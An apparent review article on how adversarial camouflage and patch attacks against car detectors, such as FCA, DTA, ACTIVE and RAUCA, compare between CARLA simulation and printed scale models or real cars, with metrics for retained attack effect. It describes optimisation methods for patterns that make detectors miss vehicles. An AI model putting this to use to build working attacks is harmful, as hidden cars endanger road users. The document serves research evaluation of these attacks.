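# Paired simulation and real-world tests of the same adversarial attack

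## What is a paired test, and how is the drop measured?

An adversarial attack on a perception system is a deliberate change to an object or scene that makes a machine-learning model misread it. Someone might cover a car in a printed pattern so that a camera-based detector fails to detect it, or alter a road sign so that the model mistakes it for another. Researchers can test an attack in a simulator, where a computer draws the car and its pattern, or they can print the pattern and point a real camera at it. In a paired test, they do both with the same attack and record a result for each. The two results may differ widely, and the size of the difference depends partly on what the researchers chose to count.

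### The model and the attack

The victim model, which the attack tries to mislead, is usually a classifier or a detector. A classifier returns one label for a whole image, while a detector also locates objects within it. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", the security field's name for a review), describe how a neural network such as YOLO or Faster R-CNN turns a camera frame into a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score. A self-driving car's software uses this list to plan a path and control the steering and brakes, so the vehicle may not brake for a car that is missing from the list.

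The attacker's pattern may be a patch, confined to one flat printed area, or a camouflage, which covers most or all of an object's surface. Software produces the pattern using a copy of the victim model. It calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the model's output, changes all the pixels a little in the harmful direction, and repeats. A pattern made this way for one fixed picture tends to stop working when conditions change. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) recounts that Kurakin and colleagues fooled a classifier in 2016 with printed pages viewed almost straight on through a phone camera, but that other groups then found that ordinary changes of viewpoint often broke the effect.

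Most of the attacks in paired tests now use a method called expectation over transformation. The attacker first chooses a distribution T of changes that the pattern may undergo before it reaches the model, such as changes in rotation, distance, lighting and camera noise, and then looks for the pattern that works best on average over all of them. If x is the original texture, x′ the altered one, y the wrong label that the attacker wants and t one change drawn at random from T, the attacker maximises $\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[\log P(y \mid t(x'))] - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}[d(t(x'),t(x))]$. The first term is the average log-probability that the model gives to the wrong label. The second is a penalty for the average visible difference d between the altered and the original object, and λ sets its weight. The algorithm can't compute these averages exactly, so it estimates them from random samples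 (batches of 40 views for the 3D objects in the original work) and adjusts the pattern after each batch. With a 3D object, t is the rendering itself. For a given pose and lighting, every pixel of the picture is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the algorithm can trace a change in the picture back to a spot on the surface.

Printing also introduces errors. Athalye and colleagues included the 3D printer's colour errors in T for the objects they meant to manufacture. Many later attacks add a non-printability score, which penalises colours that a printer reproduces badly. According to *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025), most physical attacks with full access to the victim model combine the two techniques.

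T is still the attacker's guess about the world. Athalye and colleagues concede that capturing the true distribution would require modelling every physical phenomenon perfectly, so they optimise over an approximation. In a paired test, the simulated half often draws its views from the same distribution used to optimise the pattern, while the physical half uses views from wherever the camera happened to be. The attack is therefore likely to lose some effectiveness in the physical half, even if the renderer is very good.

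### The simulator and the street

A driving simulator holds a 3D model of roads, buildings, traffic and weather, and renders what a camera at a given spot would see. The researcher places the pattern on the surface of a modelled car or sign, and the renderer computes the perspective and shadow. The usual choice is CARLA, an open-source program. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) mapped 235 studies that measure or reduce the difference between simulated and real driving tests. It found CARLA in 45 of them, far more than any other named simulator.

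Simulators allow two kinds of test. In an open-loop test, the model processes recorded or independent images, and its output does not affect the images that follow. In a closed-loop test, the model controls the vehicle, so missing a car in one frame changes the vehicle's speed and position, and therefore the next frame. An attack that succeeds in an open-loop test may fail in a closed-loop test. *SoK*, a review of attacks on autonomous driving by Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), cites an estimate by Jia and colleagues that fooling the detector in as many as 98% of frames can still leave the tracking software unaffected, because a tracker keeps track of an object for a while after the detector loses it.

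For the physical half, someone has to print or build the object, mount it, and photograph or film it, ideally with an unaltered copy in the same place for comparison. This is cheap with a toy car on a table but expensive with a self-driving vehicle. Shen and colleagues quote a price of about 250,000 US dollars per vehicle, and the test also requires a closed track and carries the risk of running an attack meant to cause an accident. *AD²* (2026), which measures three attacks on two driving models in closed loop, stays inside CARLA for this reason and leaves real vehicles to a follow-up study. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that joins simulated and physical testing, built on CARLA with a layer that passes the simulator's control commands to physical vehicles.

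The term "physical attack" can mislead, because papers often use it for any attack that could in principle be printed, whether or not anyone printed it. *Safety2Drive* (2025) runs a patch and a camouflage as physical attacks in a "CARLA simulation of physical world", and *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* (2025) scores physical attacks on 400 frames per test, also in CARLA. These tests have no real-world counterpart, so they are not paired tests.

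### Same pattern, same method, or a pasted picture

Even when an attack has both a simulated and a real-world test, the two may not test the same thing. In a same-pattern pair, both tests use the identical pattern or shape against the same victim model. In a same-method pair, the tests share only the attack method. For example, researchers might optimise one camouflage for a sedan in CARLA and another for a toy car on a desk, or attack a detector trained on simulator images in one test and an off-the-shelf detector in the other.

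A same-pattern pair is fairly easy to interpret. If the attack does worse outdoors, something about the printing, the light, the camera or the views made the difference. A same-method pair supports a much weaker conclusion, because the second pattern may be worse or the second model harder to fool. This matters because two thirds of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed assume complete knowledge of the victim model, and a pattern tuned that closely to one model may have little effect on another. A same-method pair can show that a method is able to work in both settings, but not how much of a given pattern's effect carried over to the real world.

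Many papers offer a third kind of evidence, in which software scales and tilts the patch and pastes it into existing photographs. This is not a simulation in the sense used here, because no 3D scene determines how the patch should appear, nor is it a physical test, because no camera photographed the patch. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out the typical error, which is that the pasted patch can still look front-facing at angles where a real one would be a thin, partly hidden sliver.

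They also measured the error that pasting introduces, using matched physical captures in seven real scenes. The success rates from pasting agreed with the physical ones to 93.54% in aggregate, but this average obscures large errors in close views from the side, where pasting could predict high success even though the physical patch almost never worked. Their own method, which reconstructs the real scene in 3D from photographs and attaches the patch to a surface in the reconstruction, reached 99.30% agreement. Because the patch has a place in a 3D scene, this kind of test can reasonably serve as the simulated half of a paired test, and it resembles the actual site far more than a stock CARLA town does.

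Pasting is even harder in video. *ALLUDE* (2026), which presents another evaluation system, reports that a placement error of a couple of pixels can make the inserted patch look drastically different from one frame to the next, whereas a printed patch would stay the same. This again leads to an overestimate of the attack.

### What to count

Lambertenghi and colleagues define the reality gap as the difference between an artifact, behaviour or observation obtained with a simulated or synthetic representation and its real-world counterpart. They name two ways it spoils a test. A simulator that is easier than reality gives false confidence because it misses failures that occur on the road, while one that is harder gives false alarms. For attacks, a pattern that hides a car in CARLA but does nothing in a car park is a false alarm. A pattern that fails in CARLA but works in the car park would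 give false confidence, which is the more dangerous mistake. Paired tests are unlikely to catch this second mistake, because few people will print a pattern that has already failed in simulation.

To put a number on the gap one needs an error rate. For detectors the plainest is the miss rate:

$$\text{miss rate} = \frac{\text{real objects that the detector fails to report}}{\text{all real objects in the test}}$$

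Detection papers more often give average precision. A reported box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box sufficiently, commonly if the shared area is at least half of the area that the two boxes cover together (hence "AP at 0.5"). Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects found, which is one minus the miss rate. As one lowers the confidence score that a box needs in order to count, recall rises and precision usually falls. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve,

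$$\text{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\,dr,$$

where p(r) is the precision at recall r. A fall in average precision is therefore not a rise in the miss rate under another name. It also reflects false boxes, and it covers all confidence thresholds, where a working vehicle uses one.

Attack success rate is the most common measure and the least uniform:

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{\text{images, frames or trials in which the attack reaches its goal}}{\text{all images, frames or trials}}$$

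An attack's success rate depends on its goal and on the unit counted. Shen and colleagues describe two ways to measure it for altered stop signs. One is the share of all frames, within some range of distances, in which the detector fails. The other, due to Zhao and colleagues, is the best success rate in any run of n consecutive frames. Suppose a camera approaches a sign over 200 frames, and the detector misses the sign in 50 consecutive frames and detects it in the rest. The first measure gives 25%, and the second, with n = 50, gives 100%.

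The measured success rate also depends on the attack's goal. Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 images with expectation over transformation and tested each on Inception v3, a 2015 classifier, under 1,000 random digital changes. The model gave the label the attackers had picked in 96.4% of cases and the right label in only 0.9%, so the attack succeeded 99.1% of the time if any wrong label counts. But under the same random changes, the model labeled the unaltered images correctly only 70.0% of the time, so it was wrong in 30% of cases without any attack.

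This is what the clean baseline is for: the victim model's error rate in the same setting without the attack. Subtracting it gives the attack effect, in percentage points,

$$\text{attack effect} = \text{error rate under attack} - \text{clean baseline},$$

which for those images is 99.1 − 30.0 = 69.1 points if any wrong label counts, and still about 96.4 points if only the chosen label does, since the unaltered images almost never received it by accident. The share of the effect that outlives the move to reality is then

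$$\text{retained effect} = \frac{\text{physical attack effect}}{\text{simulated attack effect}}.$$

A value of 100% means no loss, and higher values are possible. A negative value would mean that the detector did better with the pattern than without it in one half of the paired test.

Each half of the test needs its own baseline, because the reality gap exists even without an attack. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing the Safety and Robustness of Autonomous Driving* notes that the publicly released YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 detectors performed worse on CARLA images because simulated data differs from real data. In a test with such a detector, the simulator would cause some of the misses in the simulated half.

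### A worked example

In a hypothetical paired test of a car camouflage, the detector misses 10% of plain cars and 70% of camouflaged ones in the simulator. With a real camera, it misses 5% of plain cars and 35% of camouflaged ones. How much of the camouflage's effect was lost in the real world?

By raw success the attack fell from 70% to 35%, a drop of 35 points. By attack effect it fell from 60 points to 30, a drop of 30. A third answer starts from the thought that a pattern can only hide a car that the detector would otherwise have found, and divides the effect by the share of objects detected when clean:

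$$\text{normalised effect} = \frac{\text{miss rate under attack} - \text{clean miss rate}}{1 - \text{clean miss rate}}$$

That gives 60/90, or 66.7%, in the simulator and 30/95, or 31.6%, in reality, a drop of 35.1 points.

| Measure | Simulated half | Physical half | Drop | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate under attack | 70% | 35% | 35 points | 50% |
| Attack effect | 60 points | 30 points | 30 points | 50% |
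| Effect among objects detected when clean | 66.7% | 31.6% | 35.1 points | 47% |

The first two rows give the same surviving share only because the clean miss rate also happens to halve. If the physical test were moved to a dim car park where the detector missed 20% of plain cars, and the miss rate under attack stayed at 35%, half of the attack would still appear to survive by raw success. But the attack effect would be only 15 points out of 60, so the retained effect would be 25%. The normalised version would give 18.75% against 66.7%, or 28%. The raw figures alone would therefore overstate the surviving effect by a factor of about two.

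Retained effect is the sensible default because it needs only four numbers, and the normalised version is worth adding where the clean baselines differ a lot. The normalised version assumes that every object missed when clean is also missed under attack. If the pattern makes the detector notice a few cars it had overlooked, the true share of newly hidden cars is higher than the formula gives. A simulator can check for this by rendering each view twice, with and without the pattern. On a real road, the plain and painted cars rarely appear in exactly the same frame, and with few photographs the baseline is also uncertain.

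### How rare pairing is

Shen and colleagues collected 53 papers on attacks and defences in autonomous driving, mostly from leading venues between 2017 and 2021. One of their tables lists the works that tested a whole driving system instead of a single component. Three did so with a real vehicle and eight in simulation, and no work appears in both rows. (Their text gives a larger total for whole-system tests, 16 of 63 entries; the 63 exceeds the number of papers apparently because some papers count under several components.)

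The zero covers only whole vehicles, so that table would leave out a paper that put a printed patch in front of a camera and a rendered one in front of the same detector. Still, the zero fits the incentives. The reviewers rate real vehicles higher on fidelity and simulation higher on cost, safety, flexibility, speed and reproducibility, so most groups use only one. Shen and colleagues thought the loss of fidelity tolerable, partly because of one paired test they ran themselves with an altered stop sign. Four years later, Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception from 2019 to 2025 and still listed limited real-world testing among the main gaps.

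The most recent count, by Lambertenghi and colleagues, covers 235 studies of driving tests in general. For each study, they recorded whether the proposed approach ran a component in simulation, in reality, or in separate runs of both. Twenty-two studies, a little over 9%, ran perception in both. Some direct or matched comparison between simulation and reality appeared in 132 studies, but the real-world data in such a comparison may be an old recording, which cannot show what a newly printed pattern would do. None of the research targets in their classification is an adversarial attack, so we can't tell from either figure how many attack papers pair their tests.

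They also ask for benchmarks of paired runs that publish the full table of outcomes, showing how many cases passed in both settings, failed in both, or passed in only one. Attack studies would benefit from publishing the same table. For example, a camouflage could hide the car in 60% of simulated views and 60% of real ones. With equal baselines, the retained effect would be 100%, even if the camouflage worked from the front in the simulator and from the side on the road.

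## How much does a camouflage pattern lose on a printed scale-model car?

A camouflage pattern usually loses less of its effect on a printed model car than one would expect. Five camouflages published between 2021 and 2024 were tested both in simulated images and in photographs of a camouflaged model car, and their scores allow sixteen comparisons. In thirteen of these, the printed pattern kept at least 90% of its simulated effect. In nine of the sixteen, it worked better on the model car than in simulation, which is suspicious because printing a pattern and attaching it to a model can hardly improve it. The explanation is mostly how researchers set up the simulated and physical tests.

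### From a texture to a toy car

Attackers start with a 3D model of a car, typically one that comes with CARLA, and a flat image, called the texture, that covers its bodywork. Some edit the texture through a UV map, which assigns each spot on the body a spot in the image. Others tile a small square pattern over the whole car so that they can move it to another vehicle without redrawing it. They normally leave the windows, tyres and lights unchanged.

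The optimisation can't run through CARLA itself, because CARLA draws its images with Unreal Engine 4, a game engine that provides no gradients for calculating back from the picture to the texture. One way round the problem is to draw the car with a simpler renderer that does provide gradients, and to paste the result into a CARLA street scene. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *FCA* (Full-coverage Camouflage Attack), do this with a mask m that is 1 where the car is and 0 elsewhere:

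$$I_{adv} = m\cdot O + (1-m)\cdot I,$$

where O is the drawn car and I the street scene. The car has the right position and perspective, but the simpler renderer uses its own light source, so the street casts no shadows or reflections on it.

Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *DTA* (Differentiable Transformation Attack), found another way. They rendered a Toyota Camry at 75 places in CARLA, in 50 flat colours at each, and trained a neural network to predict how Unreal would shade the car in a given colour. The network provides gradients, so it can stand in for Unreal while the software optimises the pattern. The loss to minimise is

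$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[-\log\left(1-\max C(h(x_t))\right)\right],$$

where x_t is the picture of the camouflaged car under conditions t, h is the detector and C stands for its confidence scores for "car". The loss is zero if no box has any confidence of being a car, and it grows without limit as the most confident box approaches certainty. Most of the other attacks add a penalty for sharp jumps between neighbouring texture pixels, because a camera rarely captures such jumps accurately.

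In these open-loop tests, the researchers first render the car from many distances, heights and directions, with and without the camouflage, and run several detectors on the images. Then they print the pattern on paper or film and stick it on a model car, or 3D-print the car itself. They photograph the model and an unpainted twin with a phone, usually in steps of 45 degrees around the car, and run the detectors on the photographs without retraining.

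Most of the studies report average precision at 0.5. The calculations below use 100 minus that score as the error rate, which should be close to the miss rate when each picture has a single target car.

### Paper on a toy car

The earliest figures are for two attacks, Dual Attention Suppression (DAS) and FCA. DAS, which another group published in March 2021, covers only the roof, bonnet and doors, and is designed to draw the model's attention away from the car. FCA followed in September and covers the whole body. Wang and colleagues optimised FCA against YOLOv3, a 2018 detector, and tested it on four detectors not used in the optimisation: YOLOv5, Faster R-CNN, SSD and Mask R-CNN. The simulated test used 3,000 images. For the physical test, they printed the pattern on an HP colour laser printer, cut it out and stuck it on a toy car of unstated make and scale. They took 144 photographs from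 eight directions and three distances in three surroundings.

Averaged over the four detectors, FCA lowered the score by 55.8 points in simulation and by 54.0 points in the photographs, a retained effect of 97%. The individual detectors vary much more. Against YOLOv5 the effect fell from 60.0 points to 34.7, so only 58% survived, while against Faster R-CNN it rose from 52.0 to 64.6, or 124%. (The paper's text gives SSD's physical score to Faster R-CNN and the other way round. If the text is right and the table wrong, the two retained 102% and 115% instead of 93% and 124%, which hardly matters.)

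YOLOv5 was also the detector on which DAS failed. DAS lowered its score by 19.5 points in simulation, but YOLOv5 detected the DAS-covered toy in every photograph. Wang and colleagues built a version of DAS that covers the whole car, and its effect on YOLOv5 dropped from 31.6 points in simulation to 5.6 in the real-world test. They suspect that YOLOv5's design suits real-world use. Its detections may also have been more confident to begin with, since it detected the plain toy in all 144 photographs and none of the other three detectors did.

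On the other three detectors, DAS retained between 99% and 207% of its simulated effect, but these figures are not very reliable. Wang and colleagues copied the simulated DAS scores from the original DAS paper, saying that the images and detectors were identical, and they don't state whether they photographed the DAS car themselves. The ratio also becomes unstable when the simulated effect is small. CAMOU, an older tiled pattern in the same comparison, lowered SSD's score by 7.7 points in simulation and 37.5 in the photographs, which gives a retention of 485%.

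### Cars from a 3D printer

For DTA, Suryanto and colleagues 3D-printed two 1:10 models of a Tesla Model 3, one camouflaged and one plain. They photographed both from eight directions at ten indoor and outdoor places, taking 80 pictures of each. EfficientDet-D0, the detector they had optimised the pattern against, scored 98 on plain cars and 34 on camouflaged ones in CARLA. On the photographs, it scored 94 on the plain model and 34 on the camouflaged one. The camouflage therefore lowered the score by 64 points in simulation and 60 in the photographs, so it retained about 94% of its effect.

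The simulated and physical tests used the same pattern and detector, but the simulated car was a Camry and the scale model was a different car. In CARLA, the cameras were placed at three distances and three heights in 200 locations, while the photographs were all taken from roughly the same distance and height. Because of these differences, the tests fall a little short of a true same-pattern pair, though they are closer to one than most.

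The study's YOLOv4 scores compare two different patterns, so they don't form a second simulation and real-world pair. In CARLA, the group tested YOLOv4 on a pattern optimised against it. They had the time and money to print only the EfficientDet pattern, so the YOLOv4 photographs show that one. Surprisingly, the EfficientDet pattern lowered YOLOv4's score by 35 points in reality, compared with 23 points for the YOLOv4 pattern in CARLA.

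Suryanto, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *ACTIVE*, repeated the test with a smoother pattern, a different loss and YOLOv3 as the target. DTA lowers only the confidence that the object is a car, which may leave a box labelled as something else, whereas ACTIVE lowers the scores of every class so that the detector reports nothing. They wrapped the pattern around a 1:10 printed Tesla and took 240 photographs of it and 240 of a plain copy. According to the supplement to *ACTIVE*, the photographs covered five places, eight directions, three distances and two ranges of camera height.

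YOLOv3's score fell from 90.83 on the plain model car to 8.75 on the camouflaged one, an attack effect of 82 points and the largest physical effect in any of these studies. YOLOv7, a 2022 detector that the attack had not used, fell from 95.00 to 48.75. The group also tested MobileNetV2, EfficientDet-D2 and YOLOX-L, which lost between 55 and 70 points, but published no simulated scores for those three. Nine of the ten physical scores are multiples of 1/240, apart from rounding, so they are probably the percentage of photographs in which the detector found the car.

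The retained effect for YOLOv3 depends heavily on which of the paper's three simulated results one divides by. The simulated effect was 92.3 points on an Audi E-Tron in the same simulated town that the FCA group had used, 71.2 points on the same car seen from a wider range of camera positions, and 63.4 points on five other cars in new scenes. The same physical effect, 82.1 points, is 89%, 115% or 129% of these. The percentages assume that the printed pattern is the one behind all three simulated results. The group printed whichever version gave YOLOv3 the lowest score. The 129% is arguably the fairest comparison, because the five cars include the Tesla Model 3.

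### The same car in both halves

In *RAUCA*, Zhou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) came closest to a clean test of the same patterns in simulation and the real world. Both tests used the YOLOv3 detector and an Audi E-Tron, which was a 3D model in CARLA and a set of official 1:12 scale models in the real world. The researchers stuck printed textures on five of the scale models, one for each camouflage tested (DAS, FCA, DTA, ACTIVE and their own), and left a sixth plain. They photographed each model 432 times at noon, in the afternoon and at night, and another 120 times in fog from a smoke machine.

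DAS hardly worked in CARLA or on the models. The other four patterns worked much better on the models than in CARLA. RAUCA's own pattern lowered the score by 39.6 points in the simulator and by 57.5 in the photographs, and ACTIVE's by 26.1 and 53.9. The five patterns rank in the same order in both tests, so the CARLA results correctly predicted which camouflage would work best. However, the ranking changes somewhat with the conditions. In a second simulated test, with sixteen kinds of weather that the optimisation hadn't included, FCA overtook DTA. In the smoke-machine photographs alone, DTA and ACTIVE both beat RAUCA.

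Zhou and colleagues suggest that they happened to photograph the models from viewpoints that favour the attack, and their appendix makes this plausible. The simulated cameras stood 5 to 20 metres from the car, at elevations of up to 67.5 degrees. The photographs were taken at elevations of up to 60 degrees and, according to the appendix, from 5, 10 and 15 centimetres away. At 1:12 scale, those distances correspond to 0.6 to 1.8 metres from a real car. A camera that close could hardly fit the whole car in the frame, so the figures may be a mistake. But if the actual distances were anywhere near these, the pattern filled far more of each photograph than of each simulated image.

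The simulated conditions were also harsh, combining four sun heights, two of them below the horizon, with four fog densities, one of which was no fog. YOLOv3 scored 70.0 on plain cars under these conditions, against 77.0 on the plain model in the photographs. Camouflage has little further effect in images where fog and darkness already hide the car.

### A camouflage that worked in one renderer and failed in another

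Part of a measured drop or gain can come from the choice of simulator. Suryanto and colleagues showed this in *ACTIVE* without any physical object. They tested the published textures of DAS and FCA on YOLOv3 twice. In the first test, the attacks' original renderer drew the car and pasted it into the CARLA scene. In the second, Unreal Engine rendered the whole scene, including the car. They did the same for DTA and for their own pattern.

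| Pattern | YOLOv3 score in the attack's own renderer | YOLOv3 score in Unreal Engine 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain car | not given | 99.57 |
| DAS | 88.55 | 96.09 |
| FCA | 52.05 | 92.28 |
| DTA | 16.91 | 41.95 |
| ACTIVE | 1.28 | 7.29 |

FCA hid the car about half the time in its own renderer and almost never in Unreal. Assuming the plain car would have scored 99.57 in both renderers, FCA's effect shrank from 47.5 points to 7.3, an 85% loss before the pattern was printed. By the same calculation, DTA lost about 30% and ACTIVE about 6%. The group explains that Unreal gives the car a metallic finish, whose reflections wash out much of the pattern. The simpler renderer behind DAS and FCA can't draw such reflections, so neither attack was trained to withstand them.

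Zhou and colleagues, who are rivals of both groups, also found FCA weak in Unreal, where it scored 55.5, compared with 70.0 for a plain car and 62.3 for a random pattern. A rival's mistake in moving the textures is therefore a less likely explanation for the earlier result. Zhou and colleagues also swapped the renderer inside their own attack, keeping the loss and the weather data the same. YOLOv3 scored 64 on the pattern made with the simple renderer and 30 on the one made with a renderer that also reproduces the lighting.

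FCA's physical results can look like a loss or a gain, depending on which simulation they are compared with. In the photographs that Zhou and colleagues took, FCA lowered YOLOv3's score by 27.7 points. That is 58% of the 47.5-point drop in FCA's own renderer, but 191% of the 14.5-point drop that Zhou's group measured in Unreal. Neither percentage is exact, because the views differ between these tests.

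FCA removed 28 to 67 points on paper-covered models, depending on the detector and the study, but someone who had tested it only in Unreal, on the views in the table above, would have dismissed it as harmless. Underestimating an attack in this way is the more dangerous of the two errors that a simulator can cause. The most likely reason for the gap is that paper prints are duller than Unreal's car paint, so the reflections that ruined the pattern in the simulator were weaker on the models. *RAUCA*'s extended version, *Toward Robust and Accurate Adversarial Camouflage Generation against Vehicle Detectors* (2024), addresses this by changing the simulated paint to match the material of the physical camouflage.

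### Later model cars

Three more tests used variations on this routine. *Flexible Physical Camouflage Generation Based on a Differential Approach* (2024) used a 1:24 Audi Q5 and compared its own pattern with prints of RAUCA, ACTIVE, DTA and FCA, with 100 photographs of each at three distances in three environments. It reports a reduction of up to 66.7% in SSD's score and a score of 0.529 for Faster R-CNN, which was hard to fool with the other patterns. *CNCA* (2024), which generates camouflage to match a written description, again used the 1:12 E-Tron, with one plain and one camouflaged model. It optimised the pattern against YOLOv3 and also tested it on four other detectors. An earlier survey, *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023), describes an attack called CAC, for which the complete vehicle was 3D-printed.

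*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (March 2026) tested camouflage on a scale model using projected light instead of a printed pattern. The researchers fixed a 180-millimetre 3D-printed sedan to a whiteboard and projected a real-world image containing the camouflaged car onto both. For a second set of images, they projected onto whole 3D-printed scenes. The camera records real relief through real optics, but the pattern and surroundings are projected, so the test can't show how the colours would survive printing or how sunlight would change the pattern.

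### A 1:18 model in 2026

The most recent study with a full set of figures is by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, dated May 2026. Its main aim is a pattern that fools many detectors at once, including ones the attacker never had access to. The group optimised the pattern against four detectors: YOLOv3, ConvNeXt, Swin-T and ViTDet. To choose them, they compared the gradients that different detectors produce for the same image and picked those whose gradients were least alike. If g_a and g_b are the gradients of two detectors, their similarity is

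$$S = \frac{\langle g_a, g_b\rangle}{\|g_a\|\,\|g_b\|},$$

which is 1 when both detectors call for the same change to the texture and −1 when they call for opposite changes. Dissimilar detectors teach the pattern more, but their demands conflict. The software therefore divides the texture into blocks of 16 by 16 pixels and rescales the gradients within each block so that no detector drowns out the others. It gives extra weight to whichever detector is currently hardest to fool.

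Two other features help the pattern keep working on a real object. The renderer models how light reflects off the car's surface, which the renderer used by DAS and FCA did not. During optimisation, the software also blanks out random blocks of the texture, so that the pattern doesn't depend on one small area that might be covered on a real car.

For the simulated tests, the group set aside 20 places in CARLA with four kinds of lighting, camera distances of 5 to 40 metres, six camera angles above the car and 36 directions around it. For the physical tests, they applied the pattern to a factory-made 1:18 model car with aluminised matte PET film. The photographs cover various angles, distances and environments, but the paper doesn't report how many there are.

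Liu and colleagues count an image as a success if the detector's confidence in the target falls below 50%. On the model car, the pattern succeeded in 65.71% of cases against the four detectors used in the optimisation, 72.76% against convolutional networks and 70.63% against vision transformers, a newer type of network. The corresponding rates in CARLA were 76.81%, 82.08% and 79.99%. These come from the group's ablation study, which removes one component of the method at a time, and are for the complete method. Liu and colleagues put the fall from CARLA at "about 10%", which refers to percentage points, since the rates fell by 11.1, 9.3 and 9.4 points. Relative to the CARLA rates, the falls were 14.5%, 11.4% and 11.7%.

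In the ablation study, removing one component of the attack lowers the rates in CARLA about as much as moving to a real object did. That component stops the smoothing penalty from erasing parts of the pattern that are out of sight in the current view. Without it, the rates drop to 66.56%, 73.56% and 70.33%, almost exactly the physical figures. The group attributes the loss on the real object mainly to CARLA's scenes, which don't replicate the places where they took the photographs.

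These percentages aren't retained effects, because the paper doesn't report a success rate for plain cars. Some plain cars, especially at 40 metres, presumably score below 50% and would count as successes. Suppose 10% of plain cars did so in both simulation and the real-world test. The retained effect would then be 83% rather than 86% against the four detectors the pattern was optimised against, and 87% rather than 89% and 88% against the other two groups. If the plain model car was harder to detect than the plain simulated one, the retained effects would be lower still. The four detectors used for optimisation date from 2018 to 2022, so the result doesn't show how the latest detectors would do.

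### The studies side by side

The table below lists each score for the plain car first, then for the camouflaged one. The scores are average precision at 0.5, except in the rows from Wang and colleagues, which use the share of correct detections.

| Pattern and who tested it | Model car | Photos per car | Detector | Simulated score | Physical score | Retained effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
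| DAS, Wang and colleagues | Toy of unstated scale, colour print | 144 | YOLOv5 | 92.1 → 72.6 | 100 → 100 | 0% |
| DAS, same test | as above | 144 | Faster R-CNN | 86.0 → 62.1 | 88.9 → 65.3 | 99% |
| DAS, same test | as above | 144 | SSD | 81.5 → 68.8 | 78.5 → 52.1 | 207% |
| DAS, same test | as above | 144 | Mask R-CNN | 89.2 → 70.2 | 96.5 → 68.1 | 150% |
| FCA, Wang and colleagues | Toy of unstated scale, colour print | 144 | YOLOv5 | 92.1 → 32.1 | 100 → 65.3 | 58% |
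| FCA, same test | as above | 144 | Faster R-CNN | 86.0 → 34.0 | 88.9 → 24.3 | 124% |
| FCA, same test | as above | 144 | SSD | 81.5 → 28.7 | 78.5 → 29.2 | 93% |
| FCA, same test | as above | 144 | Mask R-CNN | 89.2 → 30.8 | 96.5 → 29.2 | 115% |
| DTA, Suryanto and colleagues (2022) | 1:10 Tesla, 3D-printed; Toyota Camry in CARLA | 80 | EfficientDet-D0 | 98 → 34 | 94 → 34 | 94% |
| DTA, same test | as above | 80 | YOLOv4 | 99 → 76 | 96 → 61 | none: patterns differ |
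| ACTIVE, Suryanto and colleagues (2023) | 1:10 Tesla, 3D-printed and wrapped; five cars in CARLA | 240 | YOLOv3 | 86.0 → 22.6 | 90.8 → 8.8 | 129% |
| ACTIVE, same test | as above | 240 | YOLOv7 | 92.5 → 41.6 | 95.0 → 48.8 | 91% |
| DAS, Zhou and colleagues | 1:12 Audi E-Tron, printed stickers | 552 | YOLOv3 | 70.0 → 63.8 | 77.0 → 75.6 | 23% |
| FCA, same test | as above | 552 | YOLOv3 | 70.0 → 55.5 | 77.0 → 49.3 | 191% |
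| DTA, same test | as above | 552 | YOLOv3 | 70.0 → 50.7 | 77.0 → 33.9 | 223% |
| ACTIVE, same test | as above | 552 | YOLOv3 | 70.0 → 43.9 | 77.0 → 23.1 | 207% |
| RAUCA, same test | as above | 552 | YOLOv3 | 70.0 → 30.4 | 77.0 → 19.5 | 145% |
| Joint multi-model pattern, Liu and colleagues | 1:18 factory model, matte PET film | not given | Four optimised detectors | 76.8% success | 65.7% success | none: no clean baseline |
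| Same pattern and test | as above | not given | Convolutional networks | 82.1% success | 72.8% success | none: no clean baseline |
| Same pattern and test | as above | not given | Vision transformers | 80.0% success | 70.6% success | none: no clean baseline |

In most rows the detector found the plain model more easily than the plain simulated car, which raises the retained effect. Using the normalised effect lowers RAUCA's figure from 145% to 132%, FCA's in the same test from 191% to 174%, and ACTIVE's from 129% to 122%. The difference in baselines therefore explains only a small part of the excess over 100%. The rest must come from other differences between the simulated images and the photographs, such as viewpoint, weather and paint finish.

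The table also can't separate the effect of the adversarial design from the effect of the car simply looking strange. In CARLA, an unoptimised random mosaic lowered EfficientDet-D0's score by 36 points, more than half of what DTA achieved. In *ACTIVE*'s wider test, a random pattern lowered YOLOv3's score by 21 points, an ordinary "naive" camouflage by 30, and the optimised pattern by 71. None of the four studies from 2021 to 2024 in the table reports photographs of a model car with a random pattern. A detector trained on everyday photographs may well misread any toy car covered in coloured blotches. If so, part of the retained effect would have little to do with the attack.

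## Does the pattern still work on a full-sized car?

Two tests on full-sized cars gave very different results. A printed camouflage on a Peugeot kept between 5% and 43% of its simulated effect, depending on the detector, while aluminium stickers designed to fool an infrared camera kept about 96% on two Mercedes. Most of the patterns tested on scale models kept at least 90%. The Peugeot test differed from those tests in the car and the pattern as well as the size, and any of these differences could have weakened the attack, so the result doesn't establish that scale models make attacks look more effective than they are.

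### Wrapping a Peugeot

Di, Cai and colleagues covered a Peugeot 307 sedan in printed film for *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, a preprint posted in March 2026 without peer review. They believe it is the first study to measure how well full-coverage camouflage works on a real vehicle. They couldn't afford many attempts because wrapping a whole car is expensive.

The pattern came from the group's earlier paper, *Vehicle robust adversarial texture generation based on data augmentation* (Cai, Di and colleagues, 2025), in which they optimised it against YOLOv3 on a 3D model of a different car. They used images of varying brightness and contrast, and added noise to the texture after each round of training to imitate outdoor conditions.

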